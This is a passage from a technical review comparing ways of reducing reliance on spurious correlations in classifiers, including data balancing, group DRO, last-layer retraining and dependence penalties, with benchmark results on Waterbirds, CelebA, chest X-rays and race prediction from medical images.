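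Small groups also have larger gaps between training and test performance. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, makes training concentrate on the small groups. This raised the Waterbirds result with the large penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO to fixed weights that give every group equal influence, after tuning both. Fixed weights reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, while group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI, fixed weights reached only 64.8%, lower than with ordinary training.

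### Why example weights lose their effect

Fixed weights depend on regularisation for the same reason group DRO does. Once a network classifies an example correctly, it can push the loss on that example towards zero by becoming more confident, and multiplying a loss that small by 19 makes little difference. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* points out that when a linear classifier can separate its training data, unregularised training ends at the same maximum-margin solution with or without the weights.

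The features that solution uses depend on how many examples the model must memorise. In the X-ray table, a network that relies on sex has to memorise the 50 patients who break the pattern, while one that relies on the sign has to memorise the 150 patients whose sign is misleading. Memorising more patients takes larger parameters, so training favours the sex rule. Giving the rare patients more weight doesn't change either count. If we instead cut every cell to 25 patients, the sex rule still has 50 exceptions but the sign rule has only 15, so training favours the sign.

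The paper's experiments on CelebA fit this account. With weighting, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and widening it raised the error to more than 60%. A large network trained on a balanced subset of only 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the smallest network's 11.3%.

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) also found that weights mattered early in training, but that after enough passes through the data, most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. Penalizing large parameters restored part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated these experiments and reached the same conclusion.

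### Simple balancing against complex methods

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, by Idrissi and colleagues, tested whether anything more complex than balancing is needed. Its four procedures apply class balancing or joint balancing through either subsampling, which discards examples before training, or reweighting, which draws examples from small classes or groups more often.

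The comparison also included Just Train Twice, which needs no group labels for training. It trains a network briefly, treats the examples this network gets wrong as those where the shortcut fails, and trains a second network on data that repeats those examples many times. Each method was run five times with each of 50 random combinations of settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
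|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class balancing, subsampled | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Class balancing, reweighted | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Joint balancing, subsampled | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Joint balancing, reweighted | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
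| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Joint balancing matched group DRO within the margin of error on three of the four datasets. Subsampling was about seven times faster per pass through the data. Without regularisation, its average fell by 1.5 points, compared with 12 for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO.

MultiNLI is the exception. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut is of limited use and a network has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling removes the shortcut but discards more than 95% of the data, and Idrissi and colleagues think this loss cancels the gain.

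Sagawa and colleagues reported 47.8% for tuned ordinary training on CelebA, and here it reached 79.7%. It trailed group DRO by 7 points instead of 41, so much of the original gap probably came from the choice of settings.

### Retraining the last layer

Balancing can also come after ordinary training. A network's earlier layers extract features, and its last layer combines them into a prediction. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) suspected that the earlier layers learn the right features and that the last layer merely gives the shortcut too much influence.

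To test this, they trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 94%, almost as high as that of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds, even though it relied on the background when there was one.

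Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, has four steps.

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Take held-out data with group labels and cut every group to the size of the smallest.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore most features. Repeat with ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

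Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. These results are close to those of group DRO, but the method needs group labels only for the small held-out set. However, the Waterbirds held-out set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set does, so some of the advantage may come from having more examples of the rare cases.

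Like the probes of chest X-ray models, this result suggests that a network can stop relying on group information without losing it. The earlier layers keep what they learned about the background or a person's gender, and the new last layer gives it less influence.

Retraining the last layer fails if the earlier layers never learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked an easy image of a digit on top of a harder one of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the answer, they could not recover the harder feature well, but they could when 1% of the training data were exceptions. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

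### Balancing only the answers

Class balancing is attractive because it needs no group labels. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned modern pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments and found that each way of balancing the classes can fail.

Reweighting failed on CelebA and CivilComments, where one class is about six and eight times as common as the other, respectively. Worst-group accuracy collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Blond people are the rare class in CelebA, so reweighting shows the network the same 1,387 blond men repeatedly until it memorises them. Stopping training at the right moment appears to prevent the collapse, which may be why Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned when to stop, got good results from reweighting.

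Class subsampling failed on Waterbirds, where landbirds are the common class. Cutting them to the number of waterbirds reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and their share of the data from 3.8% to 2.5%. In CelebA, the smallest group, blond men, belongs to the rare class, so subsampling keeps all of them and raises their share from 0.9% to 2.9%. Whether class subsampling helps therefore depends on whether the small groups are in the common class or the rare one, which someone without group labels may not know.

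As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues propose discarding part of the common class and then reweighting the rest. With ratios of 2:1 and 3:1 before reweighting, this gave the best results on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while plain subsampling was best on CelebA (74.1%). They also found that larger pretrained networks generally had better worst-group accuracy when the classes were suitably balanced, so the harm from larger networks in the earlier CelebA experiment does not hold in general.

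### Choosing the groups

Researchers know which attribute is the shortcut in these benchmarks, whereas a hospital may know only that its model works better for one sex. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people balance the data on the attribute for which performance differs between groups, instead of the attribute that causes the difference.

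Alloula and colleagues built versions of four datasets with two attributes each. In the chest X-ray version, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, the shortcut was a pacemaker, and the second attribute was the patient's sex. Pacemaker and disease were both present or both absent in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other. The test data contained all eight combinations of disease, pacemaker and sex equally often. The other three versions, built from handwritten digits, CelebA and CivilComments, had the same structure. They trained 306 models, using four methods and up to 15 ways of forming groups.

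The table gives their results for the second attribute, averaged over group DRO and resampling.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse-off group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and answer | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Shortcut and answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, second attribute and answer | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
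| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Balancing pacemakers against disease worked far better than balancing by sex for narrowing a gap between men and women. The small losses in the table are within the noise, but grouping by the second attribute alone lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Errors in the group labels mattered less, since balancing on both the shortcut and the answer still beat ordinary training when half of the group labels were noisy.

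Alloula and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely reweighting each choice of groups can reproduce the unbiased test data. Reweighting by sex brings the data no closer, because pacemaker and disease stay just as correlated within each sex. Balancing on pacemaker and disease brings it much closer, but in their design pacemaker and disease status still match in 73% of one sex and 36% of the other. Only balancing all eight groups removes the correlation within each sex. The remaining distance from the unbiased data had a correlation of between 0.73 and 0.97 with test performance, but computing that distance requires knowing the unbiased distribution.

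The design follows a real case in which balancing by sex did not close a gap in a chest X-ray model. Later work found that the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

### Shortcuts left unbalanced

Even a correct list of groups covers only recorded attributes. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) looked for bias that remained after balancing two collections of photographs, COCO (labelled with objects) and imSitu (labelled with activities).

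"Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough" (Wang et al., 2019) measured how well a classifier, the "attacker", could guess the gender of the people in an image from the image's correct labels alone (dataset leakage) and from a trained model's outputs (model leakage). A model's errors should make gender harder to guess, so the researchers added random errors to the correct labels until the labels were as accurate as the model. Bias amplification is model leakage minus this adjusted dataset leakage. The researchers then balanced the data so that each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women.

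| | Dataset leakage | Adjusted dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing brought dataset leakage close to the 50% expected from guessing, but amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model may use them to recognise cooking. Because children appear more often with women, the model would then predict cooking too often for women. Training with an adversary on the balanced data reduced amplification to 2.5 points on COCO and 4.6 on imSitu, but accuracy fell somewhat further.

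The measure probably overstates the problem. The attacker received the model's raw numerical scores but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and scores can reveal gender even when the final decisions treat men and women alike. Model leakage also fell by seven points on COCO, so balancing had some effect there. It fell by only two points on imSitu, which is stronger evidence that balancing did little.

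Balancing the data for one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. UrbanCars is a dataset of car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. *ExMap* (2024) reports that retraining the last layer on data balanced only for the background made the model rely less on the background but more on the object than ordinary training did. Balancing for both gave the best overall results. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) found that several methods that work without group labels, including Just Train Twice, also perform poorly on this dataset.

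One likely reason is that when a model relies more on one shortcut, it relies less on others. In *MiMu* (2025), adding a watermark as a second shortcut made image models rely less on the background. Removing a shortcut may make a model rely more on those that remain, as in the digit experiment with the green cross.

### Group labels for choosing a model

Methods that train without group labels usually still need them to choose settings and decide when to stop. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the average result fell by between 10.4 points (joint subsampling) and 24.4 points (class subsampling). Ordinary training lost 15.6 points, far more than the 5.3-point gap between it and joint subsampling when group labels were used to select both models.

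Accuracy on the worst class requires no group labels and may be a partial substitute for worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues made the same choice with either measure on all three datasets, but they were choosing only among ways of balancing the classes, with the other settings fixed. *Change is Hard* (2023) compared methods on 12 datasets and found that the best ones helped only with spurious correlations and class imbalance, not with other differences between groups.

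Newer methods have not removed the need for group labels. *ProME* (2026) infers groups during training but uses true group labels to select the final model. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) both sort competing methods by the group labels they use. In *SAGE* (2026), last-layer retraining and group DRO are still the reference methods when group labels are available. Last-layer retraining scores 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, and group DRO scores 89.9% and 88.9%.

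Such figures also depend heavily on the training set-up. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) refitted only the last layer, using features from a deliberately simple training procedure, and measured accuracy on its own pooled test data. Across its settings on Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training ranged from 20% to 84%. That range already excludes the 33 of 200 runs that fell below the minimum chosen for each method.

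## Experiments that compare balancing with disentanglement

Those benchmark studies mostly compare ways of balancing with one another. Müller and Berens compared balancing with disentanglement and adversarial removal on the same images, and also tested combinations. Their study extends a smaller comparison in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024).

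### Design of the main study

The study covers three tasks, of which only the second involves a group attribute.

| Images | Answer to predict | Correlated attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs or none | Patient's sex |
| Retinal scans | Drusen (deposits under the retina) or none | Artificial filter or none |

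As in the X-ray table, the answer and attribute match in 95% of the training images, and each answer and each value of the attribute appears in about half of them. Each trained model is then tested on three sets. The original set came with the data, the balanced set has no correlation between answer and attribute, and the inverted set reverses the training correlation, so 95% of its images show combinations that were rare in training. The inverted set is the most revealing because the shortcut gives the wrong answer for nearly every image in it.

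The networks turned each image into only four numbers, two for the task (z₁) and two for the attribute (z₂). Balancing used oversampling without a penalty, the adversarial method used an undivided representation, and the other three methods penalised dependence between z₁ and z₂.

### Three measures of dependence

Distance correlation starts from a batch of N images. For each pair of images i and j, one computes how far apart their z₁ values are, subtracts the average distance for each of the two images, and adds back the average over all pairs. This gives a centred distance A_ij. The same steps for z₂ give B_ij. Then

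dCov(z₁, z₂) = √( Σ_ij A_ij B_ij / N² )

dCor(z₁, z₂) = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √( dCov(z₁, z₁) · dCov(z₂, z₂) ).

Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1, and is high when images that are far apart in one part of the representation also tend to be far apart in the other. Ordinary correlation can miss relationships that do not follow a straight line. For example, the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) have an ordinary correlation of 0 but a distance correlation of 0.56.

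Mutual information is harder to compute, so Müller and Berens estimate it with a second network, T, in a method called MINE (mutual information neural estimation). T receives pairs of z₁ and z₂ values. In some pairs both values come from the same image, and in others they come from different images. T learns to maximise

E_same[T] − log E_mixed[e^T],

which is close to zero if T cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart. Meanwhile, the main network changes its representation to make this quantity smaller. T needs constant retraining as the representation changes, which makes the method slow.

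The third measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which here compares the distribution of z₁ values with the distribution of z₂ values. Used this way, it does not measure independence at all. If z₁ and z₂ were exact copies of each other, their distributions would be identical and the penalty would be about zero, even though each part would reveal the other completely. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed, but this seems a more basic reason. (Veitch and colleagues used MMD to compare predictions between groups, which does test for independence.)

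### Results on chest X-rays

The table gives AUCs out of 100, where guessing scores 50. The fourth column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the part of the representation used for the diagnosis.

| Method | AUC, balanced set | AUC, inverted set | Sex predicted from task representation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79 | 46 | 85% | 6 min |
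| Balancing | 88 | 84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversary | 83 | 64 | 69% | 19 min |
| Adversary with balancing | 85 | 72 | 61% | 8 min |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation with balancing | 88 | 85 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 88 | 85 | 52% | 52 min |
| Mutual information with balancing | 86 | 84 | 50% | 23 min |
| MMD | 74 | 49 | 82% | 5 min |
| MMD with balancing | 82 | 77 | 60% | 1 min |

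The ordinarily trained model did slightly worse than guessing on the inverted set. A model that used only the patient's sex would have scored 5 there, so this one must also have used some signs of disease.

Balancing alone recovered almost all of the loss. The two best methods beat it by one point, which is less than the standard deviation between training runs (3 to 5 points). Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine balancing with disentanglement, but on X-rays only one of the four combinations beat balancing alone, and only by that one point. Of the other three, mutual information matched balancing alone, MMD was 7 points worse, and the adversary was 12 points worse.

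The case for combining the two methods is stronger on retinal scans. On the inverted set, distance correlation with balancing scored 98 and mutual information alone scored 97, compared with 90 for balancing alone and 74 for ordinary training. However, the score for balancing alone had a standard deviation of 9 points across runs. On digits, balancing alone scored 97 and the combination scored 98. The clearest gain in accuracy therefore involves an artificial filter, not a group attribute.

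Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the training correlation. On X-rays, several methods helped when 70 to 85% of the images fitted the shortcut. There was no substantial gain on the digits up to 85%, or on the retinal scans until about 90%. Results from artificial shortcuts may therefore understate the problems that a natural attribute such as sex causes at weaker correlations.

### Sex in the task representation

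Balancing alone and balancing combined with disentanglement have nearly the same AUC, but sex is easier to predict from z₁ after balancing alone. Müller and Berens took each test image, found the 30 images with the most similar z₁ values and predicted the most common sex among them. This prediction was correct for 67% of patients after balancing alone, 54% after balancing with distance correlation and 52% with mutual information. Guessing would be correct for 50%. In the other two datasets, the attribute could be predicted with 80 to 84% accuracy after balancing alone, but with at most 55% accuracy after either of the other two methods.

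As with last-layer retraining, this leftover information did little harm in the test. The balanced model scored 84 on the inverted set, which it would not have done if its final layer had relied heavily on sex. The difference could matter later, for instance if a hospital reused the representation for another diagnosis and trained a new final layer on unbalanced data.

Low leakage is also easier to achieve with a representation of two numbers than with the hundreds that most networks use. With distance correlation and balancing, the z₁ values fell almost on a line, so the network effectively produced a single score. Parikh and colleagues found that single scores reveal less about sex than full representations do, so some of the apparent disentanglement may come from compression.

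A clinic that wants a representation without information about sex can train one faster with the combination than with mutual information. The combination took 3 minutes on X-rays, compared with 52 for mutual information, and 3 minutes on digits, compared with more than eight hours.

### Several shortcuts at once

Each of these tests involved a single shortcut. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extended the mutual-information method to several known shortcuts. Its network has one part for the answer and one for each shortcut, and a single penalty applies to the mutual information between the answer part and all the shortcut parts together. Two sets of adjustable weights control how much each task and each shortcut counts during training.

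In one experiment, the network's task was to tell from a brain scan whether a person was under 51 or over 57. The shortcuts were the person's sex and which of two national health studies the scan came from. In another, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with sex and age as shortcuts. Each shortcut matched the correct answer in 90% of the training images.

| Accuracy | Brain scans, inverted | Brain scans, balanced | X-rays, inverted | X-rays, balanced |
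|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% | 64.0% |
| Balancing | 81.9% | 87.3% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Distance correlation | 41.7% | 73.4% | 42.2% | 69.0% |
| Mutual information, one shortcut at a time | 45.7% | 58.9% | 51.0% | 71.4% |
| MIMM-X | 82.8% | 82.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

Fay and colleagues emphasise that MIMM-X has the highest accuracy on both inverted sets, but balancing is within one percentage point of it on those sets and almost five points more accurate on balanced brain scans. They report no margins of error. MIMM-X also depends on its adjustable weights, and without them its accuracy on inverted brain scans was only 54%.

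In these experiments, balancing also left no more information about sex in the answer part than MIMM-X did. The answer part predicted sex with 48% accuracy after balancing and 52% with MIMM-X on brain scans, and with 55% accuracy in both cases on X-rays. Müller and Berens found much more leakage after balancing, so the amount probably depends on the network and the method of measurement.

In a third experiment, only sex was deliberately correlated with the disease, while age and the presence of other lung diseases kept their natural distributions. On the inverted set, MIMM-X scored 70.2% and balancing scored 69.4%.

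Fay and colleagues also object that balancing requires extra resources. Two shortcuts create eight cells to fill, and oversampling the rare ones increased the number of brain scans by 224% from the original 2,896. The extra scans are copies, so they require more computing time but no new patients. Giving rare scans more weight would avoid the copies. Müller and Berens found that balancing took at most a minute longer than ordinary training in each of their three tasks, and was faster on X-rays.

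### Making the penalty depend on the answer

Distance correlation failed without balancing in both studies. Like any marginal penalty, it penalises a good model when disease and sex are correlated. In the X-ray table, even a perfect separation, with only the diagnosis in z₁ and only the patient's sex in z₂, would have a distance correlation of 0.9, compared with zero on balanced data. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) found the same problem with minimising mutual information and argued for measuring dependence conditionally.

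It is therefore surprising that the mutual information penalty worked so well alone. In Müller and Berens's X-ray test, z₁ predicted the disease with 80% accuracy and z₂ predicted sex with 90%. If their errors were unrelated, the two predictions would agree on about 72% of the training images, whereas independent predictions would agree on 50%. So the penalty cannot have reduced the dependence to zero. MINE gives only a lower bound on mutual information, so it may have left enough dependence unpenalized for the network to keep the signs of disease.

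A conditional measure avoids the conflict without balancing. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*, minimise

L(Y, Ŷ) + λ · dCor(Ŷ, A | Y),

where L is the prediction error, Ŷ the prediction, Y the answer and A one or more attributes. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is a class-conditional penalty. For a numerical answer, the method compares examples with similar answers. The exact calculation used to need memory that grew with the cube of the batch size, and Kavak and colleagues rearranged it so that memory grows only with the square. The penalty applies to the final prediction, so the network may still encode the attribute internally.

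Kavak and colleagues prove that in an anti-causal task, this conditional independence is enough to remove the attribute's unwanted influence on the prediction, as long as no unrecorded factor also links the image and the answer.

The experiments covered two versions of the method and six datasets. One task was to predict the labelled sex of a face when the training data correlated sex with skin tone. The two versions were 85% and 86% accurate on unbiased test images, compared with 74% for ordinary training, 84% for group DRO and 85% for adversarial training. On Waterbirds, the better version scored 87.4% and group DRO 86.5%, but another conditional penalty, CIRCE, scored 89.4%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 76.0% for the better version, 75.5% for group DRO, 61.6% for ordinary training and only 35.6% for adversarial training. These results show that a conditional penalty can match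 group DRO, but not whether it beats simple balancing, because the experiments didn't include plain resampling.

The method also needs some exceptions to the shortcut in the training data. If every diseased patient were a man and every healthy one a woman, the conditional measure would have nothing to compare. Kavak and colleagues say that this limits all methods for removing bias. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) reports a method that works without exceptions or labels for the shortcut. Without either, nobody can tell from the data alone which feature is the shortcut, so such a method must rely on an assumption about what shortcuts look like. If the assumption is wrong, the method could suppress the feature it should keep.

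Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CAD-VAE*, object to the two-part design because some features belong to both factors. In celebrity photographs, for example, a moustache is related both to gender and to whether people rate a face as attractive. They therefore add a third part for shared information, which the network may use to predict either factor, and a fourth for everything irrelevant to both. The network can then keep useful features, but some information about the group also reaches the prediction. Deciding whether that is acceptable requires the same judgement as path-specific fairness.

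### When the two remedies interfere

Balancing made the distance-correlation penalty work on images, but in another setting it can make a suitable penalty harmful. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing the data is not always the same as deleting the unwanted path from the causal graph (their Proposition 5.1). A penalty that suits the graph without that path may therefore be wrong for the balanced data.

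Their proof uses examples, one of which has the same structure as the product reviews: text → rating ← site → sex. Deleting the site would leave text and sex unrelated. After joint balancing, however, the distribution of texts for each sex is

Q(text | sex) = Σ_rating P(text | rating, sex) · P(rating),

which still depends on sex. This is why, in the invented review data, men's reviews seemed less clear than women's after balancing.

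For X-rays, balancing does have the same effect as deleting the source of the images from the graph. Two rules that ignore sex show the contrast. One diagnoses disease whenever the sign is present, and the other calls every clear review helpful.

| Positive answers, men / women | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray rule | 81.5% / 18.5% | 50% / 50% |
| Review rule | 50% / 50% | 42% / 58% |

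A marginal penalty shrinks the gap between the two figures in each cell, so it penalizes the good X-ray rule before balancing and the good review rule after balancing.

Schrouff and colleagues observed this conflict when they predicted the helpfulness of Amazon reviews, with the meaningless suffix as the shortcut. They added a marginal MMD penalty of varying strength. When they trained on the original data, a moderate or strong penalty kept accuracy almost constant as the correlation between suffix and rating changed. When they trained on balanced data, a moderate penalty made accuracy depend more on that correlation. At similar penalty strengths, the models trained on balanced data were also less accurate across the test sets.

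Causal direction thus explains why adding balancing to a marginal penalty helped with X-rays and hurt with reviews. But the review study also differed in using a language model, a different measure of dependence and a much weaker correlation between answer and attribute (0.35, compared with 0.9 for the X-rays). Nobody has yet varied the causal direction while keeping everything else the same.

One of the four examples in the proof is anti-causal, but it does not contradict this explanation. In that example, sex affects the image through an intermediate variable, and Schrouff and colleagues note that the image still depends on sex after balancing. The repaired graph contains the same path from sex to image, so it allows this dependence, and the balanced data fit the graph. Only the other three examples, which are all causal tasks, support the proposition.

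Causal direction does not explain every failure. Schrouff and colleagues added a class-conditional penalty to balanced data in three of their digit tasks, all anti-causal. The penalty changed little when the colour was purely spurious, because balancing had already solved the problem. When the colour was entangled, the penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, which had been zero. With the green cross as a second shortcut, worst-group accuracy fell to chance, apparently because the model had come to rely entirely on the cross.

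Kavak and colleagues had a better result with an unrecorded shortcut. They trained a network to judge the size of simple shapes when both horizontal and vertical position were shortcuts. A penalty on only one of them made predictions less sensitive to both, but some sensitivity remained. They did not balance the data first, and their two shortcuts may have been related to each other differently than the colour and the cross were. A clinic that knows of only one shortcut therefore cannot assume that a penalty against it will not strengthen the others.

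### A fair score from a poor model

Schrouff and colleagues also used CelebA's blond-hair task to compare balancing the data against using a penalty. The balanced training set had only 4,096 images. They tested every model on balanced data.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Gender predicted from representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 79% | 31% | 0.243 | 87% |
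| Ordinary, balanced data | 84% | 67% | 0.125 | 71% |
| Pre-trained network, balanced data | 87% | 73% | 0.111 | 74% |
| Class-conditional penalty, original data | 81% | 15% | 0.001 | 63% |

The penalized model almost perfectly satisfied equalized odds but had by far the lowest worst-group accuracy. This can happen because a model that classifies almost nobody as blond nearly satisfies equalized odds while misclassifying nearly every blond person. The penalized model's representation also contained the least information about gender, so choosing between the models by either measure would have selected the least useful one.

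The result does not show that penalties fail in general, because it comes from a single penalty strength and worst-group accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 17 points. The penalised network was also trained on the original data, so the experiment did not test the two remedies together.

Schrouff and colleagues used the comparison to work out why an equalized-odds gap remained after balancing. Pre-training improved accuracy but barely narrowed the gap, so a poor representation was probably not the main cause. They took the low worst-group accuracy under the penalty as a sign of another confounder, as in the digit task with the green cross. But they found no other recorded attribute that was strongly correlated with hair colour in the balanced data, so the cause would have to be several weak correlations or something unrecorded. This diagnosis is uncertain because Veitch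 and colleagues had found that too strong a penalty can also drive worst-group accuracy to zero.

### Causal pre-training

All these methods need a label for the attribute. A model might instead learn to rely on causal features before it receives any real data. TabPFN, a model for tabular data, was trained on millions of synthetic datasets, each generated from a structural causal model. Given a real dataset, it uses some rows as examples and predicts the rest without further training. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) tested whether this pre-training makes the model fairer.

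They first added an artificial feature to four datasets. In the training data, this feature averaged 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones. In the test data, the average for positive cases changed to −1, so a model that relied on the feature would tend to classify those cases as negative.

| Accuracy after the change | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 87% | 68% | 49% |
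| Bank customers | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| Income | 75% | 77% | 74% |
| Law students | 21% | 56% | 19% |

TabPFN was much more robust to the shortcut than the other models on the heart data and slightly more robust on the bank data, but it did no better on the income data and failed on the law data. Liu and colleagues attribute that failure to extreme imbalance in the law data. The test design may also contribute, because the feature changes only for positive cases and a dataset with many of them gives a model more chances to fail.

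Resisting the shortcut did not make the predictions consistently fairer. On the heart data, TabPFN's demographic parity gap was 0.25. Logistic regression's was 0.07, but its predictions were no better than chance. Their equalized-odds gaps were almost the same, at 0.10 and 0.11.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues removed 70% of the people in certain subgroups from the training data, such as women with high cholesterol or minority students with high admission-test scores. TabPFN remained among the most accurate models, but its equalized-odds gap on the law data was 0.33, compared with 0.23 for a random forest. On the income data, all the models had gaps between 0.32 and 0.37. Synthetic causal data can teach a model which kinds of structure are plausible, but not which people are missing from a particular real dataset.

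## Studies of clinical images

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the shortcut or knew in advance what it was. Hospital data contain correlations that nobody planted, and a model may pick up attributes that its users cannot see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally consider impossible.

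### Predicting race from medical images

Gichoya and colleagues used nine datasets of X-rays, CT scans and mammograms to test whether neural networks could predict a patient's race. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks did so with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, and the AUC stayed above 0.91 when the researchers tested each network on images from the other two collections. The AUC was up to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

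They then checked whether the networks were detecting ordinary differences, such as build or disease. If so, those factors alone should predict race fairly well.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Predict race from body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from both | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
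| Age, sex, disease and build together | Predict race from all of them | 0.64–0.65 |
| Bone density | Dim the brightest parts of the X-ray and retrain | 0.94–0.96 |

Networks still recognised race when Gichoya and colleagues blanked out any ninth of the image, so no single region was essential. They also did so when the images were filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. But the AUC for predicting race fell to 0.75 after training on data with the same distribution of diseases in each group, and to between 0.64 and 0.72 on blurred images. Gichoya and colleagues accept that many small differences together could explain part of the result.

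The finding does not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well to another institution. Their limited success with race seemed to come from known confounders.

Gichoya and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove information about race from an X-ray, because it is spread throughout the image. They also write that models able to recognize race "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes by race. Their experiments do not test that claim, and they acknowledge that they established no new disparities.

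### Encoding an attribute and using it

An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), included a more direct test. The researchers trained a network to detect disease, froze all but its final layer, and trained a new final layer to predict race, which it did with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

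Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, object that training a new final layer to predict race can show only that the representation contains information about race. The disease model's final layer has its own weights and may not use that information. Suppose the representation consists of two independent numbers, u and v, with the same normal distribution. If the disease score is u + v and race depends only on u − v, a new layer can recover race perfectly, although the disease score contains no information about it.

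Glocker and colleagues repeated the test on CheXpert with networks that had little or no opportunity to learn about race.

| What the frozen network had learned | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| To detect disease in all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| To detect disease in white patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
| To classify everyday photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67–0.75 |

The network trained on photographs had no medical images in its training data, yet its features predicted race about as well as the disease model's did. A high score for predicting race is therefore poor evidence that a model uses race. A score near chance would be more informative, because a final layer cannot use information that it cannot extract.

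### Resampling the test set

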